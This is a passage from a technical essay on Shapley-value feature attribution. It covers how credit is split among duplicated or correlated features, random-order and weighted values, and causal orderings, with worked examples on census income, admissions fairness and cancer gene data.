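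A more basic objection is that treating columns equally can mean treating sources of information unequally. Imagine that two weather stations always report the same temperature and that a model's output depends only on this temperature. Each station gets half the credit. If someone stores the first station's report twice, the three interchangeable columns get a third each, so the first station's share rises to two-thirds even though the weather and the model's output haven't changed. In the product $x_1x_3$, duplicating a column lowered the combined share instead, because the copied information was useful only together with $x_3$. Uniform weights on orderings thus assume the least about the order of the columns, but the list of columns may itself depend on arbitrary choices about how to lay out the table.

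I think this objection shows that equal credit depends on assumptions, but it isn't a reason to favour one copy over another. Any method that divides a prediction among players has to start from a list of players. A defender of symmetry can say that the analyst should choose a better list, perhaps by treating the duplicated columns as one feature, and then treat the players on it equally. Choosing that list also takes knowledge from outside the game, since the analyst can't tell from the numbers alone which of three identical columns came from the same station.

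### When retraining changes which copy the model reads

The case for equal credit is stronger when the question is about a training procedure rather than one trained model. When the copies are exact, $2x_1+x_3$ and $2x_2+x_3$ are equally accurate on the training data. If a random seed decides between them and each occurs half the time, the marginal credits average to $(1,1,1)$, which is also the conditional Shapley explanation of each model. In this example, an equal split can therefore be read as a summary of what the procedure tends to produce.

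Averaging marginal credits over retrained models and computing conditional Shapley values don't always give the same result. For the product $x_1x_3$ at an input of ones, averaging over the two versions of the model gives $(1/4,1/4,1/2)$, while the conditional Shapley values are $(1/6,1/6,2/3)$. The copied information keeps its half share under averaging, but the conditional calculation reduces it to a third.

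Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the observation about retraining into a theorem. They write $\varphi_j(f)\ge 0$ for the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for example the average absolute size of its Shapley value over the data. They then ask for a ranking $\succ$ of the features with these properties:

- Faithful: if $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$, then $j\succ k$. The ranking follows the importances in model $f$.
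- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: for any two features, either $j\succ k$ or $k\succ j$. Ties are not allowed. (This has nothing to do with the efficiency axiom, which some papers also call completeness.)

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in the same correlated group, $j$ is more important than $k$ in some model $f$ and less important in another model $f'$.

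Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j\succ k$. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for the model $f'$. But $k$ is more important than $j$ in $f'$, so the ranking is not faithful.

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They train many models with different seeds, average each feature's importance across them, and treat features as tied if the averages don't differ significantly. Features that play interchangeable roles in the data have equal expected importances, so a tie is the right description of the procedure. The tie comes from the decision not to rank features whose averages are too close. Averaging alone wouldn't produce it, because adding models shrinks the gap between interchangeable features, but which one comes out ahead is still a matter of chance.

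### How much the theorem supports equal credit

The proof is valid, but it establishes very little. According to an appendix to the same paper, requiring one constant ranking makes the result "trivially impossible" to avoid once models disagree. If two models rank a pair of features in opposite ways, no single strict ranking can match both. The practical question is whether retrained models disagree, and by how much.

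Caraker and colleagues argue that disagreement is inevitable for a random training procedure that treats the features alike, because it is as likely to produce a model that favours $j$ as the mirror image that favours $k$. This assumes that the importances are almost never equal, which they admit they argue only informally. Some procedures violate the assumption. Suppose the copies are exact and training penalizes the sum of the squared weights. The penalty on the copies' weights is $2^2=4$ for the model $2x_1+x_3$, but only $1^2+1^2=2$ for $x_1+x_2+x_3$, which makes the same predictions. Training then selects the model that uses both copies equally, whatever the seed, and even the marginal credits are $(1,1,1)$.

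Gradient-boosted trees, which build a prediction from a sequence of small decision trees, do often switch which of two correlated features ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 such models on each of 77 public data sets. In 52 of the data sets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. This figure doesn't measure how often a typical pair switches, because one unstable pair is enough for a data set to count, and data sets with more features have more pairs. The rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. When they counted pairs instead, 10 of 91 were unstable in census-income data and 168 of 435 in breast-cancer data.

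It is less clear how large a real difference between two features has to be before their ranking becomes stable. For simulated features with a correlation of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2 between their effects, the ranking flips 48% of the time in one of the paper's tables and never flips in another, so I wouldn't rely on either number.

Rankings also obscure the difference between the two value functions. At a correlation of 0.99, retraining might replace $2x_1+x_3$ with $2x_2+x_3$. At the input $(1,1,1)$, the marginal credits then change from $(2,0,1)$ to $(0,2,1)$, while the conditional Shapley values change from $(1.01,0.99,1)$ to $(0.99,1.01,1)$. The order of the first two features flips in both cases, but their conditional credits change by only 0.02 each. With exact copies, the conditional credits don't change at all, so equal credit gives a stable tie from a single model.

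Caraker and colleagues nevertheless claim that conditional Shapley values don't escape the impossibility when the features have equal effects and symmetric causal positions. Their proof starts from a model in which one feature has more conditional credit than the other. No such model exists for exact copies, which their setup excludes by requiring a correlation strictly between 0 and 1. Their experiments don't settle the question for near-copies either, because they used a software mode that fills in missing features from background data. Caraker and colleagues caution that this isn't a true test of conditional attributions.

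Readers of an explanation may not need it to be stable across retrained models. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Depending on the random seed, the letter to a rejected applicant gives either insufficient income or excessive debt as the reason. They recommend averaging over 25 models and naming the two factors jointly. But the other 24 models had no part in rejecting the applicant. Income and the debt ratio aren't copies (their correlation in the example is about 0.85), so models that weight them differently will also disagree about some applicants, such as those with a high income and unusually heavy debts. For such an applicant, the difference between the two letters may reflect a real difference in how the models work, and naming the factors jointly would hide it. Caraker and colleagues accept part of this point,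 noting that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. For debugging a deployed model, they suggest reporting its own Shapley values with a warning about instability.

The theorem therefore supports equal credit for describing a training procedure or the information its models use, but not for identifying which features a deployed model uses.

If we order the copies so that $x_1$ always comes before $x_2$, the conditional credits for exact copies are $(2,0,1)$ however often we retrain. The resulting ranking is stable and complete, so it can't be faithful to the marginal importances of every model. Caraker and colleagues calculate that, for interchangeable features, any stable and complete ranking contradicts half of the trained models. The reason for putting $x_1$ first therefore has to be something other than which copy the model uses.

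## Which attributions remain possible without symmetry

Two copies can share their credit in many ways once symmetry is gone, but a single number describes all of them. In the main example, $f=2x_1+x_3$ with $x_2$ a copy of $x_1$, the other three axioms leave open only how the copies split their overlap, the term $-2u_{\{1,2\}}$ in the conditional game. Let $p$ be the fraction of the overlap that $x_2$ bears. Then $x_1$ bears the rest and gets $2-2(1-p)=2p$, so the credits are

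$$\big(2p,\;2(1-p),\;1\big).$$

The Shapley value has $p=1/2$, and $p=1$ gives $x_1$ all the credit for the shared information. But the three axioms don't require $p$ to be between 0 and 1. With $p=2$ the credits are $(4,-2,1)$, which add up to 3 as efficiency requires. A rule that always splits $u_{\{1,2\}}$ this way, and splits every other simple game equally, also satisfies linearity and the null-player axiom. These credits make no sense as an explanation, because $x_2$ gets $-2$ even though learning it never lowers the expected prediction in this game, whatever else is known.

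Excluding such results takes another axiom:

- Monotonicity: $\phi_i(v)\ge 0$ if $v(S\cup\{i\})\ge v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$. A feature that never lowers the value gets no negative credit.

Neither copy ever lowers the value here, so monotonicity requires $2p$ and $2(1-p)$ to be at least zero. That puts $p$ between 0 and 1, and we can read it as the probability that $x_1$ comes before $x_2$ in a random ordering. The Shapley value satisfies monotonicity automatically, since an average of non-negative amounts is never negative, but anyone who drops symmetry has to add monotonicity explicitly.

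Monotonicity matters most for global attributions that divide the variance of the model's output. Knowing one more feature can't worsen the best possible guess at the output, so no feature lowers the value in these games, and monotonicity therefore rules out negative shares. If every feature in the main example has variance 1, the rule with $p=2$ would assign the copies 8 and $-4$ out of a total variance of 5.

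### Random-order values

With more than two features, a probability for each ordering takes the place of $p$. Let $w(\pi)\ge 0$ be the order weight of the ordering $\pi$, with the weights summing to 1. The credit of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v)=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\Big[v\big(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Game theorists call this a random-order value. Frye and colleagues use it to explain models and call it an asymmetric Shapley value (ASV). Uniform weights $w(\pi)=1/n!$ give the ordinary Shapley value. In the main example, $x_3$ adds 1 in all six orderings, so the credits depend only on $p$, the total weight of the three orderings that put $x_1$ before $x_2$. If every ordering with positive weight puts $i$ before $j$, the credit of $i$ measures the effect of $x_i$ while $x_j$ is unknown, and the credit of $j$ measures what $x_j$ adds once $x_i$ is known.

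Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, examined what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. He proved that a rule satisfies efficiency, linearity, the null-player axiom and monotonicity if and only if it is a random-order value for some choice of order weights.

It is fairly easy to see why. Linearity makes the credit of $i$ a weighted sum of the numbers $v(S)$, and the null-player axiom reduces this to a weighted sum of what $i$ adds to each set:

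$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}q_i(S)\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Monotonicity makes every $q_i(S)$ non-negative, because for each $S$ there is a game in which $i$ adds something to $S$ and to no other set, and no player ever lowers the value. Efficiency then connects the weights of different players. The credits must sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$ in every game, so $v(S)$ has to cancel for every other set $S$. It enters with a plus sign for each player who completes $S$ and with a minus sign for each player who joins $S$. The condition, which Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, gives in an equivalent form, is

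$$\sum_{i\in S}q_i(S\setminus\{i\})=\sum_{j\notin S}q_j(S).$$

In other words, the probability of arriving at $S$ equals the probability of leaving it. We can therefore generate an ordering by starting with no features and repeatedly adding a feature $j$ to the current set $S$ with probability proportional to $q_j(S)$. The probability of generating the ordering $\pi$ is its weight $w(\pi)$.

Derks (2005), in *A new proof for Weber's characterization of the random order values*, proves the theorem differently, using a combinatorial result. Monderer and Samet (2002), in their survey *Variations on the shapley value*, call the members of this family quasivalues. They contrast them with semivalues, which give up efficiency but keep symmetry, and so would not help someone who objects to equal credit for copies.

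Linearity is perhaps the least intuitive of the four axioms, and it isn't needed when there are three or more players. *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (Khmelnitskaya, 1999) replaces it with the requirement that a player's credit depend only on what that player adds to each set. The paper also uses a somewhat different form of monotonicity, under which a player's credit can't fall when the value rises for some sets containing the player and stays the same for all other sets. Together with efficiency and the null-player axiom, these conditions again give exactly the random-order values.

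Her result fails for two players. Suppose player 1 always gets the smaller of the two amounts it could add, and player 2 gets the larger of its two. In the first section's game with $v(1)=4$, $v(2)=2$ and $v(1,2)=10$, player 1 could add 4 or 8 and gets 4, while player 2 could add 2 or 6 and gets 6. The credits sum to $v(1,2)$, as they do in every two-player game under this rule. But player 1 gets what it would add by coming first when the players add more together than separately, and what it would add by coming last when they are redundant, so no fixed weights on the two orders reproduce the rule.

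### Why the three axioms are not enough

Frye and colleagues omit monotonicity when they write that ASVs "uniquely satisfy" efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. The rule with $p=2$ satisfies all three axioms but isn't an ASV, because its order weights would have to be 2 for the orderings that start with $x_1$ and $-1$ for those that start with $x_2$ (leaving $x_3$ aside). Khmelnitskaya states more generally that without monotonicity, the weights on orderings must still sum to 1 but some can be negative. The omission doesn't affect the credits Frye and colleagues calculate, because they define $w$ as a probability distribution.

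Other work in game theory treats the extra axiom as essential. *How to share when context matters* (Billot and Thisse, 2005) takes efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom as the common basis of a wider class of rules, and adds positivity, another name for monotonicity, to get the random-order values. Dehez observes that omitting positivity produces a much larger set of attributions. A later discussion paper, *Comment on "How to share when context matters"* (Dehez, 2026), lists several errors in Billot and Thisse's article, but the credits $(4,-2,1)$ show the need for another axiom without relying on that article.

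We might hope to repair the three axioms by requiring only that each feature's share of every simple game $u_T$ be between 0 and 1. With two features this works, but with three it doesn't. Take the earlier product $f=x_1x_3$ with $x_2$ a copy of $x_1$, whose conditional game at an input of ones is

$$u_{\{1,3\}}+u_{\{2,3\}}-u_{\{1,2,3\}}.$$

Suppose a rule gives all of $u_{\{1,3\}}$ to $x_1$, all of $u_{\{2,3\}}$ to $x_2$ and all of $u_{\{1,2,3\}}$ to $x_3$. Every share is 0 or 1, but the credits are $(1,1,-1)$, so the only feature the prediction requires gets negative credit. In a random-order value, a feature's share of $u_T$ is the probability that it comes last among the members of $T$. No ordering could produce the shares above, because $x_3$ would have to come before both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and also come last of all three.

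The word "uniquely" also means less here than it does for the Shapley value. Weber's axioms determine a family of rules, and for the same model and input, one rule in the family gives $(2,0,1)$ and another gives $(0,2,1)$. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that any order weights are compatible with the axioms and that only some of them express causal knowledge. The axioms therefore give no reason to prefer one ASV explanation over another, and a particular explanation can be justified only by the reasons for its order weights.

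### How much there is to choose

A simple game $u_T$ with $t$ members has $t-1$ free shares, because the last share follows from the others. Adding these up over all sets gives $(n-2)2^{n-1}+1$ free shares for $n$ features. That is 1 for two features, 5 for three and 20,481 for twelve.

When $n$ is at least four, different order weights can produce the same rule. Suppose one analyst gives probability one half each to the orderings 1234 and 2143, and another gives one half each to 1243 and 2134. For both analysts, features 1 and 2 are equally likely to complete the set $\{1,2\}$, and features 3 and 4 are equally likely to be added next. They therefore assign the same credits in every game, although they disagree about which full orderings are possible.

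For any one prediction, the choice matters only to the extent that the features interact. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are near-copies with correlation $\rho$, the credits in the main example become

$$\big(2-2\rho(1-p),\;2\rho(1-p),\;1\big).$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the attributions range from $(0.4,1.6,1)$ to $(2,0,1)$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. At a correlation of 0, they are $(2,0,1)$ for every $p$. The credit of $x_3$ is always 1, so an analyst can report it without defending any ordering. An analyst could check whether any feature's credit depends on the ordering by calculating the smallest and largest amounts the feature adds to any set of other features. Its random-order credits all lie between these two amounts, and each amount is the feature's credit under some ordering.

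When two features are informative only jointly, the one added second gets the credit, the opposite of what happens with copies. For the product $x_1x_2$ of two independent features that are each 1 or $-1$, the credits at $(1,1)$ are $(1-p,p)$, where $p$ is the weight on the ordering that puts $x_1$ first.

### Equal treatment within groups

Weighting feature orderings unequally can break symmetry between some features and keep it between others. Frye and colleagues usually rule out some orderings and give the rest equal weight. In their census model, four features (age, sex, native country and race) must come before the other eight. This allows $4!\times 8!=967{,}680$ orderings, or one in 495 of the possible orderings of twelve features.

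The symmetry axiom still holds within each group. Swapping age and race in an allowed ordering gives another allowed ordering with the same weight, so the two features get equal credit whenever they are interchangeable in the game. Marital status and household relationship, whose conditional Shapley values are equal, are both in the later group. If they were exact copies, the ASV would have to give them equal credit too. Restricting the orderings this way therefore doesn't resolve redundancy within a group.

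*Value theory without symmetry* (2000) studies this kind of partial symmetry in general. It divides the players into types and requires equal treatment only among players of the same type. If there are infinitely many players of each type, the possible rules correspond to independent random arrival times between 0 and 1, with the same distribution for all players of one type. The census ordering can be described this way, with each of the four early features arriving at a random time in the first half of the interval and each of the other eight in the second half.

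When the restriction doesn't divide the features into such groups, equal weights on the allowed orderings can give unequal credit to copies that we haven't ordered relative to each other. Suppose three features are copies of one another, the information they share is worth 2, and we require only that $x_1$ come before $x_2$. The allowed orderings are 123, 132 and 312. Feature $x_1$ comes first in two of them and $x_3$ in one, so the credits are $(4/3,0,2/3)$. Although we didn't order $x_1$ and $x_3$, $x_1$ gets twice as much credit because requiring it to precede $x_2$ moves it forward on average. Equal weights guarantee equal credit only for pairs that we can swap without changing the list of allowed orderings, which is a stricter condition than not having ordered them.

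A similar choice arises when the players form a network and coalitions grow along its connections. *Graph Value for Cooperative Games* weakens symmetry for such games and finds that the axioms leave a convex set of possible values. In most cases, choosing one value from this set means specifying a random ordering of the players, as they might do by agreeing on how coalitions are likely to form.

### Weights on features instead of orderings

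Choosing a weight for each feature is simpler than choosing a probability for each ordering. Shapley proposed using weights in 1953, and Kalai and Samet (1987) worked out the axioms in *On Weighted Shapley Values*. Each player $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and the members of $T$ divide the payoff of the simple game $u_T$ in proportion to their weights. Kalai and Samet give the examples of a joint project that requires more effort from one partner and a player who represents a larger constituency.

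The weighted Shapley value is a random-order value. To generate its orderings, we fill the positions from the back. We draw the last player with probability proportional to weight, then draw the one before from the players who remain, and so on. If $i_k$ is the player in position $k$, the order weight is

$$w(i_1,\dots,i_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{i_k}}{\lambda_{i_1}+\dots+\lambda_{i_k}}.$$

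A player with a large weight therefore tends to arrive late. This is an advantage when players need each other, because the last to arrive completes the job. For copies it is a disadvantage. In the main example, $x_1$ gets 2 for its own information and bears a fraction $\lambda_1/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$ of the overlap of $-2$:

$$2-2\,\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}=\frac{2\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}.$$

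With weights of 3 and 1, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 1.5. An analyst who gave $x_1$ the larger weight because it seemed more important would get the reverse of what they intended.

Guillermo Owen noticed in 1968 that raising a player's weight can lower that player's credit. Dehez calls this "an embarrassing fact" for anyone who reads the weights as importance, and reports a later result that a larger weight never lowers a player's credit if and only if the game is convex, meaning that a player adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. Redundant features add less to larger sets, so games with redundancy are not convex. Owen suggested interpreting the weights as slowness to reach a decision, which fits the late arrival of players with larger weights.

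Kalai and Samet also define a second family, which they recommend for dividing costs. It fills the positions from the front, so that a larger weight means an earlier arrival. Copies then share credit in proportion to their weights, but features that are informative only jointly do not. With weights of 3 and 1 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, the credits of these two features are:

| How the ordering forms | Copies in $2x_1+x_3$ | Product $x_1x_2$ of independent features |
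|---|---|---|
| From the back | $(0.5,\,1.5)$ | $(0.75,\,0.25)$ |
| From the front | $(1.5,\,0.5)$ | $(0.25,\,0.75)$ |

With two players, exchanging the weights turns one family into the other. But Kalai and Samet prove that with three or more players, the ordinary Shapley value is the only rule the two families share when all weights are positive.

A rule can favour the heavier feature in both columns only if it violates linearity. Dehez mentions a proposal by Guillaume Haeringer in which a larger weight brings a larger share of positive interactions and a smaller share of negative ones. The games $u_{\{1,2\}}$ and $-u_{\{1,2\}}$ add up to a game that is always zero, but if a rule splits them differently, each feature's credits for the two don't cancel. Every random-order value uses the same $p$ for both games, so an order that raises a feature's credit when it is paired with a copy lowers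 it when it is paired with a complement.

Kalai and Samet call a group of players "representatives" if any one of them achieves as much as the whole group, as exact copies do in a conditional game. They prove that, in the family that fills positions from the front, merging representatives into one player with the sum of their weights gives that player the sum of their credits and leaves everyone else's credit unchanged. Ordinary Shapley values lack this property, as the product $x_1x_3$ showed. If we instead give each of the two copies of $x_1$ a weight of $1/2$ and $x_3$ a weight of 1, then $x_3$ comes first half the time and gets a credit of $1/2$, as it did before the duplication. The copies get $1/4$ each. Unequal weights can thus prevent dilution while still treating the copies equally.

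Weighted Shapley values are a small part of the random-order family. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so with twelve features there are 11 numbers to choose, compared with 20,481 for the whole family. Kalai and Samet single out the weighted values with one more axiom about partners, who form a group in which no member adds anything until all are present. The axiom requires partners to divide their joint credit as they would if that credit were all there was to share. Kalai and Samet also allow ordered groups, in which everyone in one group arrives before anyone in the next, as a limiting case of very unequal weights. The census ASV is an example, with equal weights inside each group. The rule that only required $x_1$ to come before $x_2$ doesn't fit this form, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have to be in different groups, and $x_3$, which can come before or after either of them, would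 have to be in both.

An analyst who accepts these axioms must use some set of weights, but, as Kalai and Samet stress, the axioms don't determine which ones. In their applications, the weights come from facts about the players, such as bargaining ability, patience or the size of a constituency.

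## Choosing which features come first

When the players are features in a dataset, the obvious basis for ordering them is how they got their values. Frye and colleagues propose using causal knowledge, so that the order reflects which features influence others. This still leaves a choice of whether to put causes before or after their effects.

### Causes first or causes last

A causes-first order reveals every known cause before its effects:

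$$w(\pi)\propto\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \text{ comes before } j \text{ in } \pi \text{ whenever } i \text{ is a known cause of } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Causes here include indirect ones, and all orderings that meet the condition get equal weight. A causes-last approach reverses the condition, so that $j$ comes before its cause $i$. Frye and colleagues call the causes-first approach distal, because it favours root causes, and the causes-last approach proximate. If the analyst knows of no causal relationships, every ordering meets the condition and both approaches give the ordinary Shapley value.

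Under a causes-first order, a cause gets credit for what it changes while its effects are unknown, and its effects get credit only for what they add once the cause is known. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with bike rentals in Washington. The temperature was about 13°C on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, which is cold for October and warm for December. The paper's model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day.

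To see what the two orders do with such a pair of days, suppose a simpler model reads only the temperature and adds 100 rentals per degree. Let the average temperature be 15°C over the year, 16°C in October and 6°C in December. At 13°C, the prediction is 200 below average in either month. The credits under the conditional value function are:

| Day | Causes first: season | Causes first: temperature | Causes last: season | Causes last: temperature |
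|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | +100 | −300 | 0 | −200 |
| December | −900 | +700 | 0 | −200 |

With season first, temperature gets credit only for how far it departs from what is normal at that time of year. With temperature first, season gets no credit, because the model doesn't use it. Both rows of credits are correct, but they suit different questions. A planner who wants to know why December is a bad month needs the causes-first credits, while someone checking what the model does with a thermometer reading needs the temperature-first credits.

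If all the features in a group $U$ come before the rest, their credits add up to $v(U)-v(\varnothing)$, however the analyst orders them within the group. The total credit for a group of early causes is therefore more robust to the choice of order than the credit of any one member.

### Using partial knowledge

Analysts rarely know the full causal structure of a data set with many features. Frye and colleagues regard this as an argument for their method, because it accepts whatever causal knowledge is available. An analyst who knows a single root cause can put that feature first and leave the others in random order. At the other extreme, a complete causal graph may leave only one ordering. (It need not, since two features that don't influence each other can come in either order.)

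The package described in *shapr* (2025) simplifies this by taking a list of feature groups in causal order and treating the features within each group symmetrically. Olsen, in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, applies it to the bike data with three groups. The first contains the long-term trend, the second two season variables, and the third four weather variables. This allows $1!\times2!\times4!=48$ of the 5,040 orderings of seven features. Because season comes before weather, the calculation never uses a set that contains the temperature but not the season.

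Layers make it easy to assert more than one knows. Take the earlier example of three copies that share information worth 2, and suppose we know only that $x_1$ causes $x_2$. Feature $x_3$ has to go somewhere:

| Treatment of $x_3$ | Allowed orderings | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer as $x_1$ | 132, 312 | $(1,0,1)$ |
| Same layer as $x_2$ | 123, 132 | $(2,0,0)$ |
| Free to take any position | 123, 132, 312 | $(4/3,0,2/3)$ |

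Putting $x_3$ in the same layer as $x_1$ means that it must also precede $x_2$, and the analyst doesn't know whether it does. Only the last row imposes just the one known relationship, and no list of layers can express that constraint. The credit of $x_3$ is 0, 2/3 or 1 depending on where the analyst places it, a decision that might look like a formality.

### Sex in the census-income network

In work from 2019–2020, Frye and colleagues tested the causes-first order described earlier on their census-income network. This order puts age, sex, native country and race ahead of the other eight features. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units and correctly classified 84.7% of the people in the test set, about 76% of whom belonged to the larger income class. They estimated the conditional averages with a second neural network and computed the global credits from a million random samples.

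The ordinary conditional Shapley values, which produced the tie between marital status and relationship, give sex relatively little credit. The causes-first order gives it the most credit of all twelve features, roughly 3 percentage points of accuracy. Frye and colleagues explain that sex predicts enough of the later features (marital status, relationship, occupation and weekly hours) to be a strong predictor of income by itself.

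Three points is a sizable share of the total credit. The credits divide up the accuracy of guessing labels at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model's average output matches the class balance, guesses with no features known are right about $0.76^2+0.24^2=63.5\%$ of the time. If its probabilities are also well calibrated, guessing with all the features known is at most 84.7% accurate. That leaves at most 21 points for the twelve features to share, so sex gets at least about a seventh of them.

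The result doesn't show that the network uses the sex column. Sex could receive similar credit even if the network used only occupation, hours and marital status, because sex helps to predict all three. The credit would also largely disappear if the order were reversed. Someone recorded as a husband is almost certainly male, so once the relationship column is known, sex can add very little for that person.

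Frye and colleagues report that each of the four early features gets at least as much credit as it does under the ordinary conditional Shapley values. This is expected when early features overlap with later ones, but causes-first orders don't always have this effect, because a feature that is informative only together with a later one loses credit by coming first.

### A test for discrimination in admissions

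Frye and colleagues use a variant of the causes-last order to test for unresolved discrimination, a concept from the fairness literature. Under this concept, a sensitive attribute such as gender may influence a decision only through "resolving variables", channels that someone has judged acceptable. For example, women may apply more often to a department that rejects most applicants. If choice of department counts as a resolving variable, the resulting gap in admissions isn't unfair. The test puts every resolving variable before every sensitive attribute, so gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known.

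Frye and colleagues tested asymmetric Shapley values on two simulated admissions data sets. In both, half of the applicants are men, test scores follow a standard normal distribution, and 80% of women but only 20% of men apply to department 1. In the fair data set, admission depends only on the test score and the department. In the unfair one, it also depends on an unrecorded referral, which two-thirds of men and one-third of women have. They trained a small network on each data set, reaching 73.6% accuracy on the fair data and 73.2% on the unfair data.

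Three of the six orderings of the features put department before gender. When only these orderings are used, with equal weight, gender's global credit falls to zero in the fair data set and is clearly above zero in the unfair one. In the unfair data, gender helps predict who had a referral, so it still improves the prediction once the department is known.

Ordinary Shapley values can't separate the two cases, because they also include the orderings in which gender comes first. In the fair data set, 62% of men and 38% of women are admitted. Someone who knew only an applicant's gender and guessed with these probabilities would be right $0.62^2+0.38^2=53\%$ of the time, compared with 50% without knowing it. Gender therefore gets credit for about 3 percentage points in those orderings, even though the admissions process is fair by this definition.

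The appendix doesn't quite match the main text. It gives the admission probability in the fair data as

$$P(Y=1)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_2+2x_3-1),$$

where $x_2$ is the test score and $x_3=1$ means department 1. Frye and colleagues describe department 1 as the more competitive one, but this formula admits about 70% of its applicants and 30% of the other department's. It would therefore admit 62% of women and 38% of men, the reverse of the figures in the text. The version published in 2020 has the same formula. Exchanging the department labels in it restores the 62% for men. In the unfair data set, the same exchange gives 66% for men and 34% for women, close to the reported 64% and 36%. The discrepancy looks like a labelling slip, and it doesn't affect the logic of the test, since gender adds nothing once the department is known whichever department is easier to get into.

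More seriously, the global version of the test can miss a model that discriminates. Global credit measures how much a feature improves the prediction of the true outcome. Suppose a fair coin decides admission, but a badly trained model gives every man a probability of 0.8 and every woman 0.2. Learning that an applicant is a man raises his predicted chance of admission from 0.5 to 0.8. This adds 0.3 to the predicted probability of the true outcome for the half of men who were admitted and subtracts 0.3 for the half who were rejected. The gains and losses cancel, as they do for women, so gender's global credit is zero.

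Beyond the coin-flip example, gender's global credit is zero for every model whenever the true outcomes don't depend on gender once the features placed ahead of it are known, because the gains and losses cancel. Gender therefore gets zero in the fair data set because of how Frye and colleagues simulated the admissions, and it would have got zero with any other network too. The "unambiguous test for unfair discrimination in model predictions" that they advertise has to use the local credits instead, which are +0.3 and −0.3 for admission in the coin-flip example.

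### Genes before disease state

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, March 2026) argues that genetic data are systematically undervalued and uses causes-first orders to correct this. The study modeled relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer, using 676 for training and 169 for testing. Researchers often judge the importance of genes by removing them from a model and measuring the loss in performance. Here, removing them lowered the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, only from 0.754 to 0.731.

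Van de Wiel and colleagues argue that this understates the role of the genes, because tumour stage carries some of the same information and compensates when the genes are missing. They put genes before stage because genetic abnormalities are usually close to the root cause of a disease and affect the outcome partly by making the disease more advanced. They let age, gender and tumour site take any position, since the direction of their relationship with the genes may be unknown.

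A model with two features shows what the order does. Let $G$ be a gene variable and $D$ the disease state, both with mean 0 and variance 1, normally distributed with correlation $\gamma$, and let the model be $\beta_1G+\beta_2D$. Under the conditional value function, the credits are:

| Order | Credit of $G$ | Credit of $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Causes first | $(\beta_1+\beta_2\gamma)\,G$ | $\beta_2(D-\gamma G)$ |
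| Equal weights | $\beta_1G+\frac{\gamma}{2}(\beta_2G-\beta_1D)$ | $\beta_2D+\frac{\gamma}{2}(\beta_1D-\beta_2G)$ |
| Causes last | $\beta_1(G-\gamma D)$ | $(\beta_2+\beta_1\gamma)\,D$ |

As van de Wiel and colleagues point out, the causes-first credit of $G$ is its total effect in the sense of mediation analysis. This is the sum of the direct effect $\beta_1G$ and the indirect effect $\beta_2\gamma G$ through the disease state.

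In the cancer data, the order moves a substantial amount of credit from disease state to genes. The credits below divide up the 0.254 by which the C-index of their best model, a type of random forest, exceeds the 0.5 expected from chance:

| Feature | Equal weights | Genes before disease state |
|---|---|---|
| All gene variables | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| – expression of 500 genes | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| – molecular subtype | 0.028 | 0.043 |
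| – disease state as predicted from the genes | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Disease state | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The genes' share of the total rises from about half to about two-thirds. Two other kinds of model show a similar shift. More than half of the genes' gain comes from a variable that van de Wiel and colleagues constructed by training a random forest to predict disease state from the genes. This variable overlaps with disease state by design, and the causes-first order gives it the credit for the overlap.

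Age loses half of its small credit even though the required order doesn't restrict its position. When only one of genes and disease state comes before age, it must now be the genes, so age loses credit if its information overlaps more with the genes than with disease state.

Van de Wiel and colleagues also compared the genes' local credits across tumour stages. The credits differed between stages under both sets of weights, but much more clearly with genes first (p = 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, against 0.0014). They conclude that asymmetric values capture more of the effect that passes through disease state. But this comparison can't show that genes belong first. In the two-feature model, the covariance between the credit of $G$ and the disease state is $\gamma(\beta_1+\beta_2\gamma)$ with $G$ first and half that with equal weights. This calculation uses only the model and the correlation, so the result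 would be the same if disease state influenced the genes.

The case for putting genes first therefore rests on biology, and it is stronger for some gene variables than for others. An inherited mutation precedes the disease, but most of the gene variables here measure expression (how active each gene is), which can change as a tumour advances. If it does, the disease state partly influences gene expression, and putting genes first gives them too much credit. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading asymmetric Shapley values causally without further assumptions.

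### What an order assumes about the data

No calculation on the model can tell the analyst that an order is wrong. Heskes and colleagues show this with four causal structures that produce the same distribution of two features. Take a model that reads only $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.8 between the features and both equal to 1 in the input we want to explain. A causes-first order gives these credits:

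| Relationship | Credits of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Change in expected prediction from setting $x_1=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | $(0.8,\,0.2)$ | 0.8 |
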